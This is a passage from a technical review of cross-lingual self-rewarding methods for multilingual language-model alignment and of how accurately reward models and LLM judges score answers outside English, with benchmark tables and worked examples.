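The multilingual reward was also tested with both the prompt and the answer in the target language, which Razin and colleagues did not try. Accuracy then fell to 0.56. This may be because the prompt precedes every token of the answer. According to the training-step formula in the previous section, a training pair affects a new answer's score more when the hidden representations of the preceding text are similar. An English prompt may keep those representations closer to the ones in training. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

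Razin and colleagues compared the implicit reward with a more accurate explicit model, while Yang and colleagues showed that a weaker scorer can still improve a model. Labels that are right 65% of the time contain many errors, but some of those errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, doesn't cancel out, which may be why the length penalty mattered so much.

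In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that an English-centric model may be poorly aligned when the prompt and answer are in different languages, so its implicit rewards may be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this, since GPT-4o disagreed with about a third of the labels in the target languages. But mixing two languages, the proposed weak point, worked better in their results than using the target language throughout. Zhang and colleagues also complain that the method needs a second model to compute the reward. For many released models, the version from before preference training isn't public.

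### What the model does not supply itself

Yang and colleagues describe their method as working without external annotations, which is true of preference labels in the target languages. The preferences come from UltraFeedback, where AI models labelled the English pairs, and the scoring formula continues to rely on them in every round. Yang and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate. A developer with prompts written in Swahili would have to translate them into English before using the cross-lingual reward to score answers.

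Machine translation causes fewer problems here than in methods that translate whole preference pairs, because the model writes its answers directly in the target language and only the prompts contain translationese. *CAPO* warns that translated preference pairs may not reflect what people actually prefer. But the translated prompts still reflect what English-speaking users ask about, and users elsewhere may have different questions.

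AI models labelled UltraFeedback and also judged the results. GPT-4o measured reward accuracy and graded MT-Bench, for which it also wrote the reference answers. GPT-4 judged the X-AlpacaEval comparisons. If these judges share the labelling models' preferences, a higher win rate partly shows that the trained model has learned to reproduce those preferences in Spanish or Thai. Yang and colleagues report no human evaluation that would show how large this effect is.

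They acknowledge that an inaccurate or biased reward could harm training, as a wrong reward model can in RLHF. They also limit their claims to general preferences and leave cultural alignment to future work. The cross-lingual reward may be especially weak there because it scores every answer under an English prompt. For example, a German user's choice between the formal and informal words for "you" is lost in the English prompt, so the score can't reflect whether the answer uses the right one. The English preference pairs also contain little direct information about what people elsewhere consider polite, relevant or appropriate.

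Some human labels may be unavoidable for preferences of this kind. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) addresses preferences that language models can't label reliably, including cultural ones. Its method trains a small classifier on the model's hidden representations, using no more than 500 labelled pairs, then uses it to label more than 50,000 others for preference training. This consistently worked better than training directly on the labelled pairs. The method isn't specific to other languages, but 500 pairs is a realistic number to collect from Swahili speakers, whose choices would give the model information that its English preferences don't contain.

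## Other self-made rewards that take English as the standard

The cross-lingual reward depends on preferences that a model learned from English pairs. Other methods reward an answer in another language for matching the English answer in some respect. Most don't need a model that has already had preference training, but all assume that the English answer is worth imitating.

### Preferring the translated English answer

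In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues built preference pairs from the gap between a model's English and its other languages, which they call language-imbalance rewarding. The model answers the same prompt in English and, say, German, then translates each answer into the other language. This gives two pairs:

- For the German prompt, the English answer translated into German wins, and the answer the model wrote in German loses.
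- For the English prompt, the original English answer wins, and the translated German answer loses.

The method doesn't score individual answers. Its rule assumes that the English answer is always better and that translation doesn't reverse the order. To check this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team compared the GPT-4 grades described in the first section with grades for the translated answers, then had GPT-4 directly compare 100 pairs per language.

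| | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written in the language | 8.34 | 6.43 | 6.66 | 4.69 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
| English answer, translated | 9.32 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 7.89 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The translated answers have higher average grades in every language, but the reward is clearly better than chance only in languages the model writes badly. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 0.57 could be luck. Much of the signal in Japanese seems to come from recognising the language. Japanese reward accuracy dropped sharply after one round of training, even though the training data contained no Japanese. The team links the drop to the model giving fewer answers in the wrong language.

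The team trained the model for two rounds on 1,000 prompts per language. The plain win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.8% to 19.3% in Russian, but only from 18.1% to 21.2% in Spanish. English also improved, from 24.9% to 34.1%, even though the winning English answers were the model's own. Including the losing answers in training probably helped, because a comparison model trained only to imitate the English answers and their translations fell to 21.9% in English.

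The method depends on the model's ability to translate, since a model that writes poor Swahili will also translate a good English answer into poor Swahili. In a separate run judged by GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili, or about nine more wins on 805 prompts. When Google Translate replaced the model's own translations, the Swahili win rate reached 3.5%.

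### Why the second round added little

The length-controlled results are less favourable. The next table compares language-imbalance rewarding with the cross-lingual reward on two starting models, with results averaged over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The figures come from *LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026).

| Starting model and reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
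| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, language imbalance | 13.74% | 17.59% | 16.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cross-lingual reward | 13.74% | 20.10% | 22.02% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, language imbalance | 12.27% | 13.91% (better round) | lower in most languages |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, cross-lingual reward | 12.27% | 16.52% | 18.24% |

One likely reason for the second-round fall is that the reward becomes less accurate as the model improves. After the first round, the model writes much better German and Russian, so the translated English answer is less often the better one. Yang and colleagues found that reward accuracy in these languages fell towards the level of Spanish and French. The rule still labels every pair the same way, so more of the labels are wrong. The preferred answers in the target language are also always translations, so once the difference in quality is small, training may mostly teach the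 model to write like a translation.

Answer length probably contributed too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average plain win rate rose from 14.72% to 20.86% and then 22.18%, while the length-controlled rate fell. This suggests that the answers got longer, which the method does not penalize. In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues attribute the method's limited length-controlled gains to length bias. The fall is only 0.8 points, so chance may also explain part of it.

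The cross-lingual reward does better on both models, but its advantage may come largely from its length penalty. Without the penalty, it reached 14.25% after one round on Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, hardly more than the 13.91% from language-imbalance rewarding. It does have the clear advantage of ranking German answers against each other, whereas language-imbalance rewarding doesn't separate good ones from bad ones.

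### Matching the internal representation

Tran and colleagues' method, LaCoMSA, also ranks answers within the target language, but it compares hidden representations instead of probabilities. Answers to the same question tend to have similar representations in a model's middle layers, whatever language they are in, but they separate by language in the last layers. The method therefore uses a middle layer to compare meaning and the last layer to check the language.

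For each prompt, the model writes ten answers in the target language and ten in English. The first part of the reward is the average similarity between an answer $y$ and the English answers:

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h_{\text{mid}}(y),\,h_{\text{mid}}(y^{\text{en}}_i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The second part, $\phi(y)$, is the answer's last-layer similarity to typical text in the target language minus its similarity to typical English text. The full reward is:

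$$R(y)=r(y)\cdot\sigma\big(0.5\,[\phi(y)-r(y)]\big)$$

Suppose a Spanish answer has $r$ = 0.90 and $\phi$ = 0.3, while an answer that switched to English has $r$ = 0.95 and $\phi$ = −0.3. Similarity alone would rank the English text higher. With the language check, the Spanish answer scores higher, at 0.38 to 0.33.

As with the cross-lingual reward, DPO then trains the model on the best and worst answers. An answer counts as better if it is close to what the model usually says in English, so the typical English answer has to be good, but the reward doesn't test whether it is.

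The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO after two rounds.

| Language | Start | Cross-lingual reward | LaCoMSA | LaCoMSA without language check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.24% | 21.19% | 22.75% | 25.96% |
| Spanish | 11.32% | 16.88% | 18.63% | 1.53% |
| Russian | 11.05% | 18.11% | 14.69% | 1.13% |
| German | 10.17% | 17.92% | 17.92% | 1.85% |
| French | 11.56% | 17.12% | 18.61% | 1.39% |
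| Average | 12.27% | 18.24% | 19.08% | 6.37% |

LaCoMSA's average gain of 6.8 points is the largest in this comparison, but its lead over the cross-lingual reward comes from English. Over the other four languages, LaCoMSA is ahead after one round, at 17.1% against 15.5%, but both methods end with an average of 17.5%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods end almost equal, at 22.07% and 22.02%.

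Without the language check, the model learned to answer in English. It initially answered 75% of Spanish prompts in Spanish, but only 34% after one round and under 1% after two. With the check, the share rose to 90%. Across the four target languages, the share of answers in the right language rose from 76% to 89%. If wrong-language answers never won and the others got no better, this increase alone would have raised the average win rate from about 11.0% to 12.9%. Most of the improvement to 17.5% must therefore have come from something else.

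Scores on a second test, the multilingual MT-Bench, did not reveal the failure. After two rounds, the model without the language check answered Russian questions in Russian only 14% of the time, yet its Russian score from GPT-4o had risen from 6.01 to 7.78, close to the 7.80 scored by the model with the check. Tran and colleagues explain that X-AlpacaEval reveals the problem because it compares each answer with a reference answer in the target language.

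The method uses no preference labels or translated answers during these rounds, but it isn't as self-contained as Tran and colleagues suggest. The prompts were Google translations from the cross-lingual experiment, and the starting model had already trained on English preferences. The reward also doesn't directly measure grammar or tone. Middle-layer similarity depends little on wording, and the last-layer check only identifies the language, so stilted Spanish can pass both. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similarity in meaning may miss what depends on culture or context.

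### Agreeing on the final answer

For mathematics, a reward can ignore the wording and compare only the final answers, which should be the same whether the problem is in English or Thai. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*.

They took 1,000 English word problems from GSM8K and had the model translate them into ten other languages. The model then attempts every problem 32 times in each language. The reward for an attempt that ends in answer $a$ is $\log q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is how often that answer appears in a comparison group. The team tested three groups:

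- attempts in the same language, which is close to majority-vote self-training in one language
- attempts in English
- attempts in all languages combined

With English as the standard, an answer gets a reward of log 0.01, or about −4.6, if no English attempt produced it, and 0 if all of them did. This variant works only if the most common English answer is usually correct. The combined variant requires the correct answer to be common across the languages, so English has no special weight.

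The team tested the variants on MGSM, a set of 250 school-level word problems that people translated from English. Average accuracy for each variant is as follows:

| Model | Before training | Same language | English | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 33.1% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |

For the larger model, comparing across languages produced more than three times the gain of using the same language. The English and combined variants performed similarly. The paper's main results give 59.3% for the combined variant, and its figures for individual languages average 60.2%, so the English variant's lead could be under one point.

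Results by language are available for the combined variant, including a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Language | 1.5B, before → after | 7B, before → after | 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4 → 50.3 | 78.6 → 81.8 | 84.2 → 88.4 |
| Spanish | 48.8 → 63.2 | 40.2 → 72.4 | 75.2 → 87.8 |
| French | 48.1 → 56.4 | 48.2 → 71.6 | 48.8 → 82.2 |
| German | 41.2 → 53.6 | 60.4 → 75.2 | 61.6 → 89.2 |
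| Russian | 46.5 → 55.2 | 37.4 → 76.0 | 44.0 → 88.4 |
| Chinese | 41.2 → 54.0 | 49.2 → 59.6 | 80.8 → 88.0 |
| Japanese | 31.6 → 36.0 | 49.8 → 55.6 | 47.2 → 80.8 |
| Thai | 34.6 → 48.0 | 54.8 → 73.2 | 66.0 → 81.6 |
| Bengali | 12.0 → 21.2 | 30.0 → 54.8 | 37.6 → 65.6 |
| Telugu | 4.4 → 7.2 | 18.2 → 24.0 | 21.8 → 44.6 |
| Swahili | 2.8 → 5.2 | 19.8 → 17.6 | 40.4 → 49.6 |

The gains are large in most languages but uneven in the weakest ones. Swahili scores rose by nine points in the largest model and not at all in the middle one. A reward for reaching the English result does little to help a model that barely understands the Swahili question or translated it badly.

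Some of the starting figures look too low. Before training, the 7B model did worse than the 1.5B model in Spanish and Russian, which is hard to explain by ability. Another team measured the same 7B model, without this training, at 66.4% on a version of MGSM that includes Indonesian, which is higher than the score Elhady and colleagues report after training. Many of the early errors may therefore have come from the prompts or the rules for extracting the final answer, and the model may partly have learned to give its answers in a form the scorer could read.

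Elhady and colleagues also compared their self-consistency method with two others. Language-imbalance rewarding, applied to the same models, reached 54.6% for the 7B model and 65.7% for the 14B model, compared with 59.3% and 76.9% for self-consistency. It also lowered the 7B model's scores on three harder science and mathematics tests, while self-consistency raised them. Models trained only on English reasoning came closer, at 55.9% and 75.6%, but they mostly reasoned in English before answering in the user's language and needed about three times as many tokens.

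This reward gives no credit for the explanation. A Thai solution can be ungrammatical, or contain two errors that cancel out, and still get full marks if the number is right. Elhady and colleagues say their model keeps reasoning in the language of the question, but the reward doesn't require it.

### Judging against an English solution

A judge that reads the whole solution could catch such errors, if it understands the language well enough. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) help the judge by showing it a correct English solution that the model in training can't see. They call this solution privileged information and their method SP3F.

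The method first trains the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to copy English solutions that GPT-5-Nano translated into 18 languages. Then the model writes eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4o-mini compares every pair, choosing the answer closer to the English solution. An answer's reward combines its win rate against the other seven with one point each for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language.

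This isn't self-reward in the strict sense, since the judge, the translations, the English solutions and the answer key all come from outside the model. It is still a useful test of English as a standard, because Sutawika and colleagues measured what the English solution adds to the judge's accuracy:

| Pair shown to the judge | With English solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning and right answer, against bad reasoning and wrong answer | 85.8% | 76.4% |
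| Good against bad reasoning, both with the right answer | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Good against bad reasoning, both with the wrong answer | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The English solution helps the judge most when neither final answer is correct, which is common early in training. When both final answers are correct, it makes the judge slightly less accurate, perhaps because the matching result draws attention away from the reasoning.

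The gain after training is much smaller. Models whose judge saw the English solution averaged 64.6% over four tests, compared with 63.5% for models whose judge didn't. Removing the judge and keeping only the three checkable rewards had a larger effect, lowering the average in the team's main comparison from 61.9% to 57.8%. The judge helped only in mathematics, where it added 7.2 points on MGSM and 12.3 on a harder test. It slightly lowered scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge.

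### Translating there and back

A reward can also take English as the standard without using a judge. In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into the target language and back, and the reward measures how closely the result matches the original. The original must be worth translating, but the reward does not measure whether the original's content is true.

The reconstruction can also be perfect when the intermediate text is bad. A model that translates "it's raining cats and dogs" word for word, as *está lloviendo gatos y perros*, can easily recover the English idiom, although a Spanish speaker would say *llueve a cántaros*. The natural version might be translated back as "it's pouring" and score lower. A model could even leave the text in English and get a perfect score, so this reward needs a language check as much as LaCoMSA does. The translate-to-English reward in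 the previous section had a similar weakness.

### When the English answer is wrong for the user

Suppose someone in Germany asks in German which number to call in a medical emergency. The correct number is 112. The English version of the prompt doesn't mention Germany, so a model trained mostly on American text will probably answer 911. Suppose the model answers 911 in 30 of 32 English attempts and 8 of 32 German attempts, and 112 in the rest.

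Language-imbalance rewarding would almost always reinforce the error, because its rule ranks the translated English answer higher. A German answer that says "call 911" would usually be preferred to a correct one. LaCoMSA would tend to do the same, because German answers that give 911 are closer in meaning to the English ones, but the effect might be weak because one number is a small part of a long answer. A round-trip reward would give a high score to a faithful German translation of the wrong advice.

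For cross-lingual self-consistency, the result depends on the comparison group. Elhady and colleagues applied it only to problems with a numerical answer, but the same formula works here:

| Comparison group | Reward for 112 | Reward for 911 |
|---|---|---|
| German attempts | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| English attempts | −2.77 | −0.06 |
| English and German combined | −0.90 | −0.52 |
| English, German, French and Spanish combined, with French and Spanish split like German | −0.55 | −0.86 |

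The English standard heavily penalizes the correct answer. The combined standard works like a vote between languages, and the correct number wins only after French and Spanish are included.

Suppose that, under SP3F, six of eight German answers give 112, while the other two and the English solution give 911. A judge that follows its instructions would prefer the two wrong answers to all six correct ones, so the wrong answers would have a win rate of 0.93 and the correct ones 0.36. An answer key taken from the same English source would add another point for 911. A German key would instead add a point for 112, and the correct answers would win by 1.36 to 0.93. An independent check can therefore outweigh a bad English standard if someone supplies one.

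### Where English is the better guide

The case for these methods is much stronger when a question has the same answer in every language. In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 70.0% of the MGSM problems in English but 45.6% in Spanish before training. Replacing its Spanish answers with its English ones would therefore produce a net gain of about 24 correct answers per hundred. Using English as the standard would give such a model better training labels.

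The variants of cross-lingual self-consistency support this argument. On the 7B model, the English standard gained 16.8 points, while the same-language standard gained 4.6. Elhady and colleagues attribute the English variant's result to English answers being less noisy and English starting accuracy being at least 18 points higher than that of any other language. They still prefer the combined standard, because English won't be the strongest language for every model or subject.

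In mathematics, Yang and colleagues kept a problem for language-imbalance rewarding only if the model's English solution was correct, which they could check because GSM8K comes with answers. After two rounds, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 64.0% in Spanish and from 46.8% to 57.0% in German. These gains show how much English solutions can improve accuracy in other languages when the wrong ones are filtered out using known answers. Open-ended prompts have no known answers, so the method accepts every English response to them, including 911.

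## How accurately models judge text outside English

A developer can score an answer in its own language, using a written judgement or an explicit reward model, instead of comparing it with an English answer. In widely used languages, the best of these scorers are now almost as accurate as they are in English, at least on translated tests. The evidence for their accuracy is weaker in languages such as Swahili and Basque, and weaker still for detecting faults of grammar, tone or cultural fit in any language.

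### M-RewardBench, a translated test

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench's English answer pairs into 23 languages. Each language has about 2,870 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning (mathematics and code).

The labels come from the English pairs, on the assumption that the better answer stays better after translation. To check this, the team had native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. They agreed with the English label on 80% to 87% of pairs at first, and on 94% to 98% after the team filtered the data and discussed the disagreements. Most disagreements came from what the team calls annotation errors, such as choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team settled these cases according to what the safety pairs were meant to test, so the higher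 figures don't measure independent agreement.

The table shows six of the 23 scorers.

| Scorer | Type | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Written judgement | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Written judgement | 76.6% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% | Korean, 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written judgement | 63.8% | French, 67.6% | Turkish, 59.9% |
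| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit reward model | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Explicit reward model | 70.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Explicit reward model | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |

Written judgements were on average 3% less accurate in other languages than in English, while explicit reward models and implicit rewards were each more than 8% less accurate. An explicit reward model can still be the better choice despite this larger drop. The table allows a fairly direct comparison between written judgements from Llama 3.1 8B and URM, an explicit reward model built on the same base. URM's accuracy varied twice as much between languages, but it was more than eight points higher in every language except Hebrew, where the two were level.

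Outside English, the ten best models lost 2.3 points on reasoning and about six on each of the other categories. Code and numbers look much the same in any language, which probably helps. On ordinary chat, URM lost 20.8 points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.6.

Average accuracy across all 23 scorers ranges from about 64% in Persian to 70% in Portuguese. The range would probably be wider if the test included languages with very little training data, such as Swahili or Telugu.

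### MM-Eval, a test built for several languages

In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) objected to translating whole preference sets because translation can introduce errors that affect the verdict, and a translated English test misses problems that arise only in other languages. They instead built five sets of pairs covering 18 languages, including Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu.

| Subset | Pairs | Languages | Why the winner is better |
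|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | It solves a school-level maths problem correctly |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | People ranked it higher in Open Assistant |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | It is right about a rhyme, a homophone or alphabetical order |
| Language hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | It has no stray words from other languages |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | It refuses an unsafe request |

The overall accuracy of the 12 scorers ranged from 51.0% to 76.2%. Skywork-Reward, an explicit reward model, came first, and a version of GPT-4 came second with 74.6%.

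The safety pairs show the largest gap between English and low-resource languages, 18.4 points on average. Skywork-Reward was right on 91% of them in English, 66% in Swahili and 65% in Basque. Each language has about 90 safety pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. GPT-4 scored 52% in English, 38% in Swahili and 33% in Basque. Scores below 50% mean it usually chose the unsafe answer, so these pairs partly measure whether a judge favours compliance over refusal. The gap on the linguistics pairs was 12.8 points, but Galician, with 75 pairs, is the only low-resource language there.

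The order was reversed in mathematics, where GPT-4 judged 84% of pairs correctly in Swahili and 85% in Telugu, compared with 76% in English. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the solutions, and Son and colleagues suggest that its wrong solutions are less convincing in languages it handles badly. GPT-4 may therefore have scored well in Swahili only because the errors were easy to spot.

The chat pairs are the only ones whose labels come from people's rankings of conversations in each language, and they show no clear English advantage. GPT-4 agreed with the human ranking on 69% of pairs in English, 73% in Spanish, 68% in Russian and 83% in Chinese. Skywork-Reward agreed on 65%, 67%, 70% and 56%, in the same order. These figures don't support a ranking of the languages, because each language has only 40 to 97 pairs and the questions differ between languages. The chat subset includes no low-resource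 languages.

### Why English preferences carry over

If explicit reward models need preference pairs in every language, most languages will have to do without such models. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether English pairs are enough. They credit *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, with showing earlier that reward models can transfer between languages, but note that it covered simple tasks and an encoder-decoder design, which most current language models don't use.

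Researchers collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used each language version to train reward models from two 3-billion-parameter models. They then tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench.

| Test language | Llama, translated training pairs | Llama, English training pairs | Qwen, translated training pairs | Qwen, English training pairs |
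|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained models won all eight comparisons, by 4.0 points on average. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the starting models' hidden representations. These models had learned from text in many languages and could already represent an answer's content in each one. A reward model can then learn from English pairs which features of those representations go with good answers, provided the training doesn't damage the representations.

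To measure the damage, the team gave each reward model the same text in five languages and put the five hidden representations into a matrix. They then calculated how large its biggest singular value is relative to all five:

$$f=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}$$

$f$ is 1 if the five representations all point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they are equally long and unrelated. Training on English changed $f$ the least, and training on Korean pushed it furthest towards 1. On this account, representations of a text and its translation should be related but not identical. A reward model that represented Korean and English versions of an answer identically couldn't penalise an answer for being in the wrong language.

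This evidence is only a correlation. The English-trained models learned from original text, while the models they were compared with learned from machine translations. Poor translations could both damage the representations and lower the accuracy. The results by subject also suggest that translation quality matters. By my calculations from the published scores, the English-trained models led by 11.7 points on reasoning, 2.4 on safety and 1.9 on difficult chat, and had no lead on ordinary chat. Without reasoning, where translation can easily garble code and formulas, their average lead falls from 4.0 points to 1.5. In ordinary Chinese chat, they were 11 and 14 points worse. The experiment therefore supports using good English pairs over machine-translated copies, but it didn't test pairs from Korean or Chinese speakers.

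### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Multilingual training can improve judges further. *mR3* trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 judging examples in 72 languages, teaching them to copy reasoning written by a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. R3, an earlier judge from an overlapping team, was trained only on English.

| Scorer | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
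| Qwen3-14B, before judge training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3, 14B | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, 14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual, 49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 68.4% |

Before any judge training, the gap between English and the average of the 23 translated languages is only 1.2 points for Qwen3-14B, so most of the progress since 2024 came from better general models. Multilingual judge training added less than two points on each multilingual test for the 14-billion-parameter model, but it added 3.1 points on M-RewardBench and 3.4 on IndoPref for the 4-billion-parameter model.

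A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DPO pairs labeled by mR3 raised the model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini over 23 languages from 39.1% to 45.2%. Labels from Nemotron raised it to 47.0%, although Nemotron was almost ten points less accurate than mR3 on MM-Eval. On general knowledge in 44 languages, mR3's labels produced the better model, which scored 68.8%, compared with 66.1% for the model trained on Nemotron's labels.

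*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam et al., 2026) tested 22 judges that read both images and text. Each judge was given an image, a question and two answers, with the text in one of 25 languages. GPT-5 judged 81.7% of pairs correctly in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the only language in the set that the paper classifies as low-resource. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, judged 69.6% correctly in English and 62.0% in Kazakh. Accuracy may fall more when judges have only text, because the image is the same in every language and can help them detect false statements. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

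### What translation does to the results

Translation errors can make a judge look worse outside English than it is. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when Laskar and colleagues replaced their translator, Gemini 3 Pro, with the weakest Gemini model they tried. That drop is larger than the gap between the judge's accuracy in English and in Kazakh. Gureja and colleagues found a smaller effect, with accuracy 1 to 3% higher on Google's translations than on an open translation model's.

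English content and labels can have the opposite effect. A translated test contains questions that English speakers asked and preferences formed on English answers, so it may favour a scorer trained on similar English data. If so, multilingual training should help more on IndoPref, which contains Indonesian preferences, than on M-RewardBench. This was true at 14 billion parameters, where mR3 led the English-trained R3 by 1.5 points on IndoPref and 1.1 on M-RewardBench, but not at 8 billion, where it led by 1.3 and 2.6. The two judges also had very different amounts of training data, so the comparison can't show whether translated tests favour English training.

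### The same answer in different languages

Even a judge with similar accuracy in two languages may give different verdicts on the same pairs. If it is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Indonesian, its verdicts could differ on as many as 40% of them. Gureja and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs with the same verdict and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A judge that gives the same verdict on 85% of pairs, when chance would produce 50%, has a kappa of 0.7. No scorer agreed perfectly with its own English verdicts. The most accurate scorers weren't always the most consistent. For example, Llama 3 70B was less accurate than Gemma 2 9B but changed its verdicts less often. Most disagreements were about chat, where there is often no objectively correct answer.

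For self-reward, inconsistent verdicts could mean training a model to prefer one answer in English and the opposite one in Indonesian.

Son and colleagues looked at scores instead of choices, using a separate set in 122 languages. The good answers are reading tests that people had translated, each with a passage, a question and answer choices. For the bad answers, the team mixed up parts from different tests. A judge should score the good tests well above the bad ones, by the same margin in every language. The team summarised this in a consistency index:

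$$\mathrm{LCI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

The margin $\Delta S_i$ is the average score of the good tests minus that of the bad ones in language $i$. The index divides each language's margin by the largest margin and averages the results, so margins of 4, 3 and 1 points in three languages give (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.67. The proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6. The index measures only how even the margins are across languages, so a judge with the same tiny margin in every language would score 1.

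Earlier research had found that model judges are too generous in low-resource languages. In these results, bad answers did get higher scores in those languages, but good answers got lower ones, so both moved towards the middle of the scale. If a self-rewarding loop pairs the highest- and lowest-scored of several answers, the gap between their scores would be smaller in such a language, and more pairs could be tied or ranked in the wrong order.

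The language of the judging prompt also affects accuracy. *mR3* compared three set-ups for judging non-English answers. Judges were most accurate when both the instructions and their reasoning were in English, slightly less accurate when only the reasoning was in English, and least accurate when both were in the answer's language. After multilingual training, however, judges reasoning in the answer's language outperformed the untrained models reasoning in English. The cross-lingual reward, which involves no written reasoning, also worked best with an English prompt.

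### Three ways to misjudge an answer

A judge model can also score a text wrongly because it doesn't understand it. Prometheus 2, an open judge model, gave a reading test about when human ancestors began to walk upright 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam. Its feedback on the Malayalam version criticized a question about a device's battery life, but the test had no such question. It also gave a jumbled test 1 in English and 5 in Amharic. The reading tests are good at exposing this failure because the good and bad versions differ so plainly. M-RewardBench can expose it too, but a wrong verdict there may also come from bad translation or a difficult question.

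M-RewardBench mostly can't show whether models miss faults in a text's language, because the team removed prompts about English spelling, rhyme and grammar that don't translate. Its separate German and Chinese translation pairs, in which human translators had rated the quality of each translation, are more useful. When the two translations were far apart in quality, GPT-4o chose the better one 95% of the time from English into German and 98% into Chinese. When they were closer, it chose the better one 61% of the time for German and 80% for Chinese. With 100 pairs in each group, the 61% result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

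MM-Eval's language-hallucination pairs test whether a judge notices stray foreign words, a cruder fault. GPT-4o chose the answer without them only 69% of the time, which matters because GPT-4o also checked the labels in the cross-lingual experiments. Self-Taught-Evaluator, an open judge with 70 billion parameters, got 98% of these pairs right but only 60% of the linguistics pairs, so spotting foreign words doesn't imply broader knowledge of a language. None of these subsets specifically tests register, such as whether a German answer uses the right word for "you".

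A judge that applies English speakers' preferences to other languages would do well on M-RewardBench, because the benchmark's labels are English preferences. Gureja and colleagues found cases in which native speakers reversed the original preference, but they left cultural preferences to future work. Detecting this failure requires labels from people who use the language being judged. MM-Eval's chat pairs and IndoPref have such labels, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from English norms or something else.

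### From other models' answers to a model's own

Most of these results concern answers that the judge didn't write. GPT-4o's results on the language-hallucination pairs come closest to an exception. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, adding foreign words to one on instruction, and native speakers checked and sometimes edited the other. As judge, it preferred the clean answer in 76% of Arabic pairs but only 63% of Basque and 62% of Bengali pairs, so it evidently doesn't always notice faults that it added itself.

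Models could find it harder to judge their own answers than the pairs in these benchmarks. Many benchmark pairs contrast a right answer with a wrong one, or a refusal with compliance, while a model's own answers to the same prompt may be almost equally good. A model may also favour its own style. If it writes ungrammatical Swahili because it doesn't know the grammar, it will probably miss the same errors when it judges.

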